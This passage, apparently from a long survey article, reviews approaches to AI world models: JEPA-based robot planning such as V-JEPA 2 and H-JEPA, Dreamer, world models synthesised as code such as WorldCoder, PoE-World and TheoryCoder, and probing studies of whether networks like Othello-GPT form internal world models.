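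*CF-JEPA* (2026) describes another remedy, inverse dynamics. A small additional network takes two successive encodings and predicts which action came between them. It can't do that unless the encodings capture what the action changed.

A model can pass the bell-curve test and still fail to represent the robot it is meant to control. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on DROID, a collection of robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects differ from clip to clip. Because the background hardly changes within a clip, an encoder can give each clip its own fixed code. Those codes are perfectly predictable and well spread out, but they contain no information about what the robot is doing. Planning performance was zero until the researchers added inverse dynamics. Prediction alone therefore doesn't determine which variables a network should learn, and the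 designers had to build in the assumption that the effects of actions matter.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, without any data about actions, by hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict the encodings of those patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video from the DROID dataset, together with a record of how the robot's hand moved.

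A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system encodes that picture and the current camera image, then generates 800 random movements of the hand and gripper. It runs each movement through the predictor and measures how far the predicted encoding is from the goal's. It keeps the best movements, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again. The same method can compare sequences of several movements, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

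Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. In one of them, they also tested NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates video, and Octo, a network that imitates human demonstrations without planning. The table gives the success rates in that laboratory, with ten trials for most entries.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
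| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Across both laboratories, V-JEPA 2 placed the cup successfully 80 per cent of the time and the box 65 per cent. It took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. This supports LeCun's claim that planning takes less computation when a model predicts encodings rather than pixels.

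The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at only grasping it, even though placing requires grasping, so luck can strongly affect the results of ten trials. People also did part of the planning for the placing tasks by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages. The researchers had tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

### Longer plans and larger models

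*H-JEPA*, which researchers at AMI Labs and several universities published in October 2026, tries to make the machine find its own intermediate stages. It stacks several JEPAs, each taking steps twice as long as those of the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down. The bottom level chooses the actual movements.

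In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 per cent of the time with a single-level model and 73 per cent with a three-level model, which also used less computation for planning. The higher levels discarded information about the robot's legs but kept its location, which is what matters for finding a route, although nobody had specified what they should keep. The gain came from combining these more abstract encodings with intermediate goals. When the three-level system used its top encoding only to measure distance from the goal, without setting intermediate goals, it succeeded 22 per cent of the time. A version that set intermediate goals but used the same encoding at all three levels beat the single-level model, but succeeded only a little more than half as often as the full system.

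Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63 per cent. Three levels did badly in a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. On DROID, Zhang and colleagues could only compare the planned movements with those of a human operator. They haven't yet tested the hierarchy on a physical robot.

To study how scale affects such models, a Meta team trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *RoboJEPA*). They fitted a curve to the prediction errors of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely forecast the errors of the larger ones. On real-robot video, where those errors were a little over 0.2, the forecast was off by about 0.0006.

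As training computation grew, models learned easier tasks before harder ones. In simulation, models could move the arm after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and get round an obstacle after about 10²¹, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²². On a real robot, given only a picture of the desired result, the largest model succeeded in 67 per cent of grasps, 50 per cent of lifts and 27 per cent of pick-and-place attempts. The rates for the model half its size were 60, 30 and 21 per cent.

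The fitted curve also levels off at a minimum error, as the one for language models does. By its published constants, a model trained with 10²² operations is already within about 10 per cent of the lowest error that more computation could achieve with the same data and training method. Zholus and colleagues lowered this minimum by training on longer sequences of predictions and sharper images. Better methods therefore still help, but enlarging the network alone will soon bring little improvement.

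French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts *RoboJEPA* as AMI's work, but the paper itself lists Meta. Mahmoud Assran, one of its senior authors, has since joined AMI. AMI has published research but has not released a product. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even partners and suppliers of world-model start-ups sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on.

### Practicing in imagination

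Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses a learned world model differently, as a place to practice. The model predicts the next encoding and the reward, and a decoder redraws the frame from the encoding. The decoder prevents collapse because it couldn't redraw different frames from identical encodings. A separate network tries out actions in imagined sequences and learns by reinforcement which ones lead to reward, so it can act immediately without searching through candidates.

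DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, though it had to practice in the game itself. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned a model of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and trained entirely inside that model instead of in the game. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 got one in 0.7 per cent of hour-long attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent of attempts.

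*Sub-JEPA* (2026) argues that encodings trained to reconstruct images may contain little information useful for control. Dreamer's results show that such encodings can be good enough, at least in a game, which weakens LeCun's case against predicting appearances. The results also show how a robot could get the kind of practice that proof checkers give AI systems for mathematics. But someone has to define a reward for Dreamer for each task, while V-JEPA 2 needs only a picture of the goal.

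### Video generators

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a scene that a user can move around in, drawing each new frame in response to the user's movements. It is a world model in the broad sense because it predicts what the user will see after an action. But its output is a picture, so an agent would have to inspect the frames to find out whether a tower in the scene is stable, and the frames may be wrong. *The Flip Test* used near-identical scenes to show this problem in other video models. According to Transformer, agents can stay in Genie 3's worlds for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping.

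Some generators now produce explicit 3D models as well as pictures. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a network that can rebuild a real scene from one or more photographs as a 3D model that an ordinary program can measure. The network's own representations are still latent, and World Labs expects the network to keep improving with more training computation.

### Between the two camps

LeCun and Tenenbaum agree that an intelligent agent simulates the effects of its possible actions before choosing one, and that predicting text is a poor way to acquire that ability. They disagree about where the model's variables should come from. LeCun wants a neural network to learn them from large amounts of data, which is close to Sutton's advice, and *RoboJEPA* takes its scaling curves from research on language models. But LeCun still designs much of the system by hand, including its division into modules.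 In the 1980s he developed the convolutional network, which Brooks later used as an example of how much human ingenuity remains in learning systems.

Advocates of explicit models object that no one can read what a JEPA has learned. V-JEPA 2 needs its goal as a picture, and no single picture can express "anywhere but near the edge", a goal that a program storing positions can state in one line of code. Assran and colleagues hope to connect such models to language. A latent model is also harder to correct, for example when a pan turns out to be full. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts itself during planning when an object weighs less than expected.

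The gap may be narrower in theory. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), Klindt and colleagues proved that a JEPA trained with a bell-curve penalty can recover the world's underlying variables up to a linear map. For the blocks, each number in the encoding would then be a weighted sum of quantities such as positions and speeds, which simple algebra could separate given some labeled examples. But the proof holds only under certain conditions, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that research from LeCun's circle in the same month found current models still brittle. Some built-in structure also seems to help. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) uses depth during training to steer a JEPA towards physical structure, and gets more transferable encodings from outdoor robot video.

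Supporters of scaling can point out that LeCun's approach also needs a lot of data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, yet it has learned much less than the child about handling a box. Increasing the training set from 2 million clips to 22 million raised the encoder's average accuracy on six recognition tests by only one percentage point. The most useful recordings show ordinary tasks from the point of view of the person doing them. These are so scarce that start-ups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras while cooking and doing laundry, Transformer reports.

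Language models may also acquire enough of a world model as a by-product of their training, or reach human-level ability before the alternatives are ready. LeCun accepts that they handle symbols well, so their success in mathematics doesn't contradict him. Robots test his view better. Zholus and colleagues also tried π₀.₅, a robot controller built on a language model that accepts images. It succeeded in 53 per cent of pick-and-place attempts, about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA, but in only 5 per cent of grasps and none of the lifts. They suspect it failed to lift because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. They caution against comparing the two systems directly, because π₀.₅ received written instructions instead of a goal picture and had extra training on DROID.

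## World models written as programs

LeCun is right that nobody can list every rule of a kitchen by hand, but a machine might be able to write many of them itself. Some researchers want a system to record what happens when it acts, express the pattern as code, and run that code to plan. People can read and edit this code, called an executable world model, but mostly don't have to write it. Nearly all the tests so far use simple games, which suit the approach because a game's rules are already a program.

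### Learning the rules of a video game

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent, worked this way before language models could write useful code. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built it to learn new games about as quickly as people do (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). It describes every game in a fixed language called VGDL. A description lists the kinds of object and how each moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. With ten kinds of object, EMPA's version of the language can express more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games.

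EMPA uses Bayes' rule to compare descriptions. Suppose a red square moves one step to the right three times in a row. A projectile flying right at that speed would always do this. An object that wanders at random, either staying put or stepping to one of the four neighboring squares, would do it with probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. EMPA treats all descriptions as equally likely beforehand, so the projectile description is now 125 times as probable as the random one.

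To resolve its remaining uncertainty, EMPA looks for collisions it hasn't seen. If the player has never touched a green square, EMPA plans a route to one, even if it is far away, to find out what happens. It plans by running the most probable description as a simulator and searching through possible futures. The search also rewards partial progress, such as getting closer to a useful object. When the researchers replaced the directed exploration with random moves, EMPA failed badly at many games, because a player moving at random rarely fetches a key and carries it to a door.

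Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain colored square, so nobody could recognize a key by its shape. The efficiency score was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and higher than people's on roughly two thirds of all the games. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a newer system, did no better on average. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and never solved the others.

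A factor of ten is a generous standard. Tsividis and colleagues don't present DDQN as a fair rival, since it starts without any of the knowledge that people bring to a game. EMPA also had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects and their positions, and its theories were in the same language as the games, so it could almost always represent the true rules. The comparison shows that the right prior knowledge can make learning far more efficient, perhaps a thousandfold, but not how a machine could acquire that knowledge.

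### Writing the rules in Python

VGDL can express little beyond what happens when two objects collide. A general-purpose programming language such as Python can express almost any rule, but it allows far too many programs for a machine to try them one by one. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models avoid trying them all. Training on a huge amount of code does much of the searching in advance, so a language model can propose a plausible program straight away.

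Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built a learning loop around this ability, using GPT-4. The state is a list of objects with names, coordinates and properties, such as whether a door is locked. The loop has five steps:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and records each transition: the state, the action, the next state and the reward.
2. GPT-4 reads some of these records and writes two Python functions, one to predict the next state and one to predict the reward.
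3. An ordinary program runs the functions on every recorded transition.
4. If any predictions are wrong, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and repairs the code, for up to 50 rounds.
5. A planner uses the code to search for good actions. The agent carries them out, and any wrong prediction starts another round of repairs.

Every repair creates another version of the program, so the system has to choose which version to repair next. It estimates each version's chance of leading to a perfect program, starting from the share of transitions the version predicts correctly. A version that gets 60 per cent right starts at 0.57, and one that gets 50 per cent right starts at 0.50. If two repairs of the first version fail, its estimate falls to 0.44, and the system becomes more likely to try the second.

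Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder wrote a working model from its first 50 actions and could use the same code to solve levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning takes more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. A language model that reasoned in writing before each move solved only 15 per cent of the basic levels. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its simple planner rather than to its model of the game.

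Many other agents use a language model to predict the result of every action. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes those models, which simulate the world themselves, from WorldCoder's, which builds a simulation. Writing the Sokoban program with GPT-4 cost about $15, and the agent could then plan any number of moves without calling GPT-4 again.

### Combining many small programs

A single program has to get everything right at once, which becomes harder as a game gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead have a language model write hundreds of small programs, called experts, that each describe one regularity. Each expert assigns a probability to every possible next state. The system raises these probabilities to the power of the expert's weight and multiplies them together:

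p(next state) = (1/Z) · p₁(next state)^w₁ · p₂(next state)^w₂ · …

Z is the sum of the products over all possible next states. Dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

For example, a player with a wall immediately to the left might press the left button. Rule 1 has a weight of 1 and moves the player left when the left button is pressed. Rule 2 has a weight of 2 and keeps the player in place when there is a wall on the left.

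| Next position | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Weighted product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 0.11 |
| Same place | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 0.88 |
| One step right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.073, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. With equal weights, the player would be as likely to move left as to stay. Away from the wall, rule 2 gives all three positions the same probability. That probability cancels out when the system divides by Z, so the prediction is the same as rule 1's. An expert can therefore leave the prediction unchanged in situations it doesn't cover.

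PoE-World sets its experts' weights to make the recorded play most probable, then deletes experts whose weights are close to zero. It can therefore drop one bad rule without rewriting the rest. It also learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet have sunk into a platform.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. For each game, they gave it a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, that showed the basic mechanics. The demonstration for *Montezuma's Revenge* earned no reward. PoE-World then practiced for at most 3,000 steps. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a rearranged version of *Montezuma's Revenge* with more ladders and enemies. The table compares PoE-World with WorldCoder, which had the same demonstrations and planner, and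 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no world model. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, 100 points means the player got the first key.

| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Altered *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
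| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less experience than PPO, but it lost at Pong by a wide margin, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. Despite the scores of 100, the planner reached the key in only five of nine attempts in the original *Montezuma's Revenge* and four of nine in the altered one. Still, it reached a reward that PPO never found in 20 million steps, which is strong evidence that a roughly correct model helps when success requires a long sequence of particular actions.

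PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge* had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the room and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. Splitting the model into parts therefore seems to matter as much as writing it in code.

### Planning at two levels

An accurate program can still be slow to plan with, because there are so many possible sequences of actions. TheoryCoder, built by Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, reduces the search by planning in two stages. In their version of Sokoban, one high-level action is "push this box into a hole". Its description includes a precondition (the box is not yet in a hole) and the intended effects (the box ends up in a hole and no other box gets stuck in a corner). A classical planner arranges such actions into a rough plan. A second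 planner then uses a Python model of the game, written by GPT-4o, to find the key presses that produce each action's intended effects.

On one Sokoban level this took 0.4 seconds, compared with 150 seconds when the system searched through key presses alone. On another, it found a plan in 25 seconds, while searching through key presses alone found none in 500. If a plan fails in the game, TheoryCoder sends GPT-4o the difference between what the world model predicted and what happened. The name of the high-level action that failed helps GPT-4o find the part of the code that needs changing.

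The researchers compared TheoryCoder with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on several games. In *Baba Is You*, the player can change the rules by rearranging words. For example, forming the sentence "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. TheoryCoder solved all 13 levels with seven calls to GPT-4o, while o1 failed five of them. o1 still failed four when its prompt included the correct rules and a high-level plan. It therefore failed mainly at working out the consequences of rules, which a program does exactly.

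TheoryCoder also had help, because the researchers wrote the high-level actions by hand for each kind of game. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this is tedious and that people may disagree about the right actions. The effect about stuck boxes, for example, is crucial because without it the planner can store one box in a way that makes the level impossible to finish.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes TheoryCoder-2, which has the language model write the high-level actions as well. The prompt describes the goal and gives a few toy examples from unrelated settings, such as an "eat" action that turns something uneaten into something eaten. In a simple labyrinth, the system wrote an action for moving onto an object, and later reused it in a maze and in Sokoban. It solved some harder tasks that other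 program-writing agents could not. On the simplest games, though, every method succeeded, and a language model that planned its moves directly used the least text. Writing a world model is only worthwhile when the problem is difficult enough or the agent can use the program repeatedly.

### Learning programs without text

The language models in these systems had all learned about keys, doors and computer code from human writing. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a machine can discover program-like rules without human writing. Its model, the Neural Theorizer, trains on pairs of observations, one from before a change and one from after, with no labels or descriptions.

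One network takes both observations as input and picks a symbol from a fixed-size list. A second network applies the operation this symbol stands for, and the process repeats until the result matches the later observation. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training, but the same symbol has to work in many examples, which pushes each one towards a reusable operation. To favor short explanations, the system multiplies the error after each step by a penalty that grows with the number of steps, and learns from the step where the product is smallest.

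In one test, an object makes up to three hidden moves on a 10 × 10 grid. Baek and colleagues trained the system on a third of the possible combinations of moves. They then gave it a pair showing a new combination and asked it to apply the same change to a different starting position. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on this task and 0.85 on sequences of up to eight moves. A network that used a single symbol for the whole change scored 0.98 on familiar combinations and zero on new ones.

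Longer chains were difficult when each step had to be exact. In an arithmetic test, the hidden operations were multiplication by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so the system might have to explain how 73 became 273,750 (× 5 four times, then × 3 and × 2). Unaided, it succeeded in no more than 4 per cent of such cases. When it generated about a thousand candidate programs and took the most common one, its success rate rose to between 52 and 71 per cent, depending on how much of the training data it had seen. It had evidently learned the operations but often chose the wrong ones.

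These programs are only partly explicit. A person can read the sequence of symbols, but the meaning of each symbol is encoded in a neural network, and Baek and colleagues say that nothing guarantees it will match a human concept. They also regard the work as a proof of concept, limited to small artificial problems without noise. It still shows that a network can learn reusable rules without first being trained on text.

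### Many programs fit the same data

Suppose an agent has pushed a crate across open floor 20 times. The rule "a crate moves when pushed" fits all 20 observations, and so does "a crate moves when pushed, unless another crate is behind it". More pushing on open floor won't show which rule is right, so a system that learns rules from experience needs another way to choose.

When several programs fit the data, WorldCoder looks for an optimistic one, meaning one in which some sequence of actions leads to a reward. For example, an agent told to open a door with a key may wrongly assume that touching the key earns a reward. Acting on this assumption still brings the agent closer to the door and produces new data. In Minigrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors, WorldCoder could solve the harder tasks without earlier practice only when it used this rule. *Twin* (2026) applies a similar loop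 to unknown games with hidden controls and goals, as in ARC-AGI-3. The agent may act only after its program reproduces every observed transition, and it uses optimism only when planning.

Another common rule is to choose the shortest program, as the Neural Theorizer does. But when Baek and colleagues penalized length too heavily, the system began to treat combinations such as "left, then down" as single operations, and its score on new combinations in the grid fell from 0.98 to 0.16.

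Testing a program on more data helps only if the data include the situations that matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds to a small board game a rule that decides the winner by material when play reaches the move limit. The rule settles 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the rule can correctly predict every transition in a sample of random games, and it was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions its planner considered. But it won only 40 per cent of games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with about 50 per cent in a fair match.

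The probability that N random games all miss a rule is (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the share of games in which the rule comes up. For this rule, 20 games would miss it 60 per cent of the time and 100 games 8 per cent. Rarer rules need much larger samples. A better remedy is to test the program on games between good players, because those games reach the situations that a planner will steer towards.

Aguilar Martín also tried to repair the program by giving GPT-5.4 and its smaller version examples in which the missing rule had decided the game. Neither model worked out the rule, though both reliably translated written rules into code. He concludes that completing the description works better than adding examples, but he tested only a few small games. WorldCoder did infer rules from its own observations, but they were of well-known kinds, which are an easier test of whether a language model can learn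 from observations than an unusual rule is.

### Chance, hidden state and messy scenes

WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *CASSANDRA* (2026) therefore had to restrict WorldCoder to the predictable variables of a simulated business when comparing the two systems, leaving out profit, which depends partly on chance. CASSANDRA adds a probabilistic model for such variables. PoE-World handles chance by giving probabilities, and handles some hidden information by letting each expert use the history of the game instead of only the latest frame.

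Card games require more care in modeling what each player knows. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model write an extra function that infers hidden states, such as an opponent's cards, from what a player has observed. Mistakes in that function are hard to catch because a program can predict every transition correctly and still infer the hidden state incorrectly. In a small game that Aguilar Martín designed to show this, a faulty function passed all 8,156 checks on random play and then lost every game.

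A more basic limit is that these systems need a ready-made list of objects. EMPA, WorldCoder and both versions of TheoryCoder receive the objects and their positions as input. PoE-World gets them from software that reads the Atari console's memory. This software was so unreliable that the researchers corrected it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. A video of a kitchen has no such memory to read. A vision network could supply the list, but it would have to classify a pile of wet cloths as one object or five, and any mistake would carry over into the program.

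Some explicit models learn from pixels. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) cites one that plays simple Atari-style games about as well as DreamerV3, with far fewer parameters. It builds its structure while it plays, but such methods have so far worked only on a limited scale. In their own framework, Da Costa and colleagues fix most of the structure in advance, because even ten variables can depend on one another in more than a trillion patterns. They say the core unsolved problem is learning structure and numerical values together at scale.

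It may also be impossible to describe some scenes with a manageable set of rules. PoE-World's 4,000 lines predicted the next set of objects entirely correctly in only 31 per cent of frames from random play of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from 1984. Folding cloth and splashing water are much harder to write rules for. *Code World Model* (2026) splits the work between a coding agent, which maintains the state and rules of a scene as a program, and a learned video model, which draws the result, including detail that would be impractical to write as code. This keeps the important facts readable, but the program still has to contain every detail that affects what happens next.

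### For or against scaling?

Advocates of scaling can claim these systems as a success. EMPA needed a language that people had designed for describing games, and a network trained on a vast amount of general text and code made that language unnecessary, which is the pattern Sutton describes. Much of the knowledge in the programs also comes from that training. Tang and colleagues think WorldCoder learned Sokoban, a game from 1982, quickly in large part because GPT-4 already knew it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had their language model write ordinary Python instead of probabilistic programs because it did so much better with ordinary Python, presumably since its training data contained far more of it.

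The same networks do badly when they have to play without a program, which supports the opposite answer. Aguilar Martín had a language model write the rules of Connect Four as code and gave the code to a standard search algorithm. The combination beat the same language model, choosing its own moves, by 29 games to 1. TheoryCoder, using the weaker GPT-4o, did better than o1. The network isn't needed once the program is right, and in these cases the improvement came from checking the code against observations and searching through its consequences, not from a larger network.

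These answers conflict less than they seem to, because scaling can improve the language model that writes a program without replacing the program. The remaining disagreement is over whether people need to build the loop of writing, testing and planning. Language models can already write code to measure a picture when they have the tools, and a sufficiently capable one might build and test a simulator without being told to. Sutton's side could then say that general learning had produced the method as well as the program. But the system would still be reasoning with an explicit model, which Tenenbaum could say was what it had been missing.

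## Do large networks form world models without being designed to?

The language model that wrote correct rules for Connect Four still played badly when it chose its own moves. The rules it wrote don't show what happens inside the network when it picks a move. If a large network learns a sound model of whatever produced the text or moves it is trained to predict, nobody needs to build one in. But if it learns a collection of shortcuts that work in familiar cases, an explicit model may help where those shortcuts fail.

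Researchers use two tools to look inside networks. A probe is a small separate program trained to read a variable, such as the color of a disc on a game board, from the network's internal numbers. An intervention changes those numbers so that the probe gives a different reading, and the network then continues computing from the changed numbers. If the output changes to match the new reading, the network was using that information.

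### Reading a game board from the inside

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both tools to Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs of their own color, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The training data represented each move as one of 60 tokens and included no picture of the board or statement of the rules.

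After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained the model without any game that began with it.

The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. A probe with an additional non-linear layer got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best point in the network, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network.

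For the intervention, the researchers picked a square and decided what it should contain, for example a black disc instead of a white one. They then adjusted the network's internal numbers x in small steps:

x ← x − α · ∂(loss)/∂x

Here the loss measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated this in the later layers and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On boards that no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network used its internal board, since it could not have seen those positions in training.

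The linear probes had failed mainly because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard went beyond one small network. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

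### What the input gives away

A probe can also score well because the input makes the answer easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

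In Othello, predicting each disc's color from who placed it, and ignoring later color changes, gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe for black and white discs scored 74 per cent, below this baseline, so its result is not evidence that the network tracks the game. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline is 81 per cent and the probe scores 99, closing more than 90 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Since the color changes are the hard part, this supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board.

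Other researchers had used probes to read the coordinates of named places from Llama 2's internal numbers, and Garg's check weakens some of their well-known findings. Worldwide, the letter combinations in a name alone explain 61 per cent of the variation in location, but the probes do clearly better. For places in New York City, the letters explain 33 per cent, while probes on the smallest and largest versions of Llama 2 explain 22 and 36 per cent, so the New York results are not good evidence that the model has a map of the city.

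The evidence that networks form models of people has the same problem. Probes on the chat version of Llama 2 identified a user's age, gender, education and social status with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, but a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the network has a model of its user.

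### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can represent its current location without accurately representing how places connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. The first network found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips.

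Nearly every turn was legal, but that is a weak test of whether a network has a world model. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random has no model of the grid, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. The test also cannot distinguish two situations that allow the same next move and differ only in what is possible many moves later.

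Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Their distinction test checks whether the network can identify continuations that are possible in only one of two situations.

They also forced detours by occasionally replacing the network's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

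| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of such continuations found) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid route without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid route, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid route, 10% chance per turn | 8% | 100% |
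| Valid route, 75% chance per turn | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour per turn, most trips would therefore have no detours, and a single detour must often have been enough to ruin a route.

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by routes from the network trained on random walks. The map contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

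That network still handled most detours, so a flawed map can be good enough for many purposes. The variety of the training data seems to matter a lot. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and continued almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts rarely reach unusual positions, so their games contain few examples of how to continue from one.

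### Predicting orbits without gravitation

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two bodies, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions that a description of ellipses can't. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn something like Newton's law.

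Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits. The researchers then gave it some correct values of the gravitational force and trained it further to predict the rest. This should have been easy if the network had already been using forces to predict orbits, but its predictions were poor.

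The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When a simple method made predictions from the true positions, velocities and masses, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

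Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained an Othello network to draw the board. It often drew the wrong board, but frequently one that allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The network seemed to keep as much of the board as it needed for its next prediction. They connect this to other researchers' finding that an Othello network relies on a collection of separate heuristics. What the network had learned was still useful. After further training, it identified which color had more discs with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for a network that had not first learned to predict moves.

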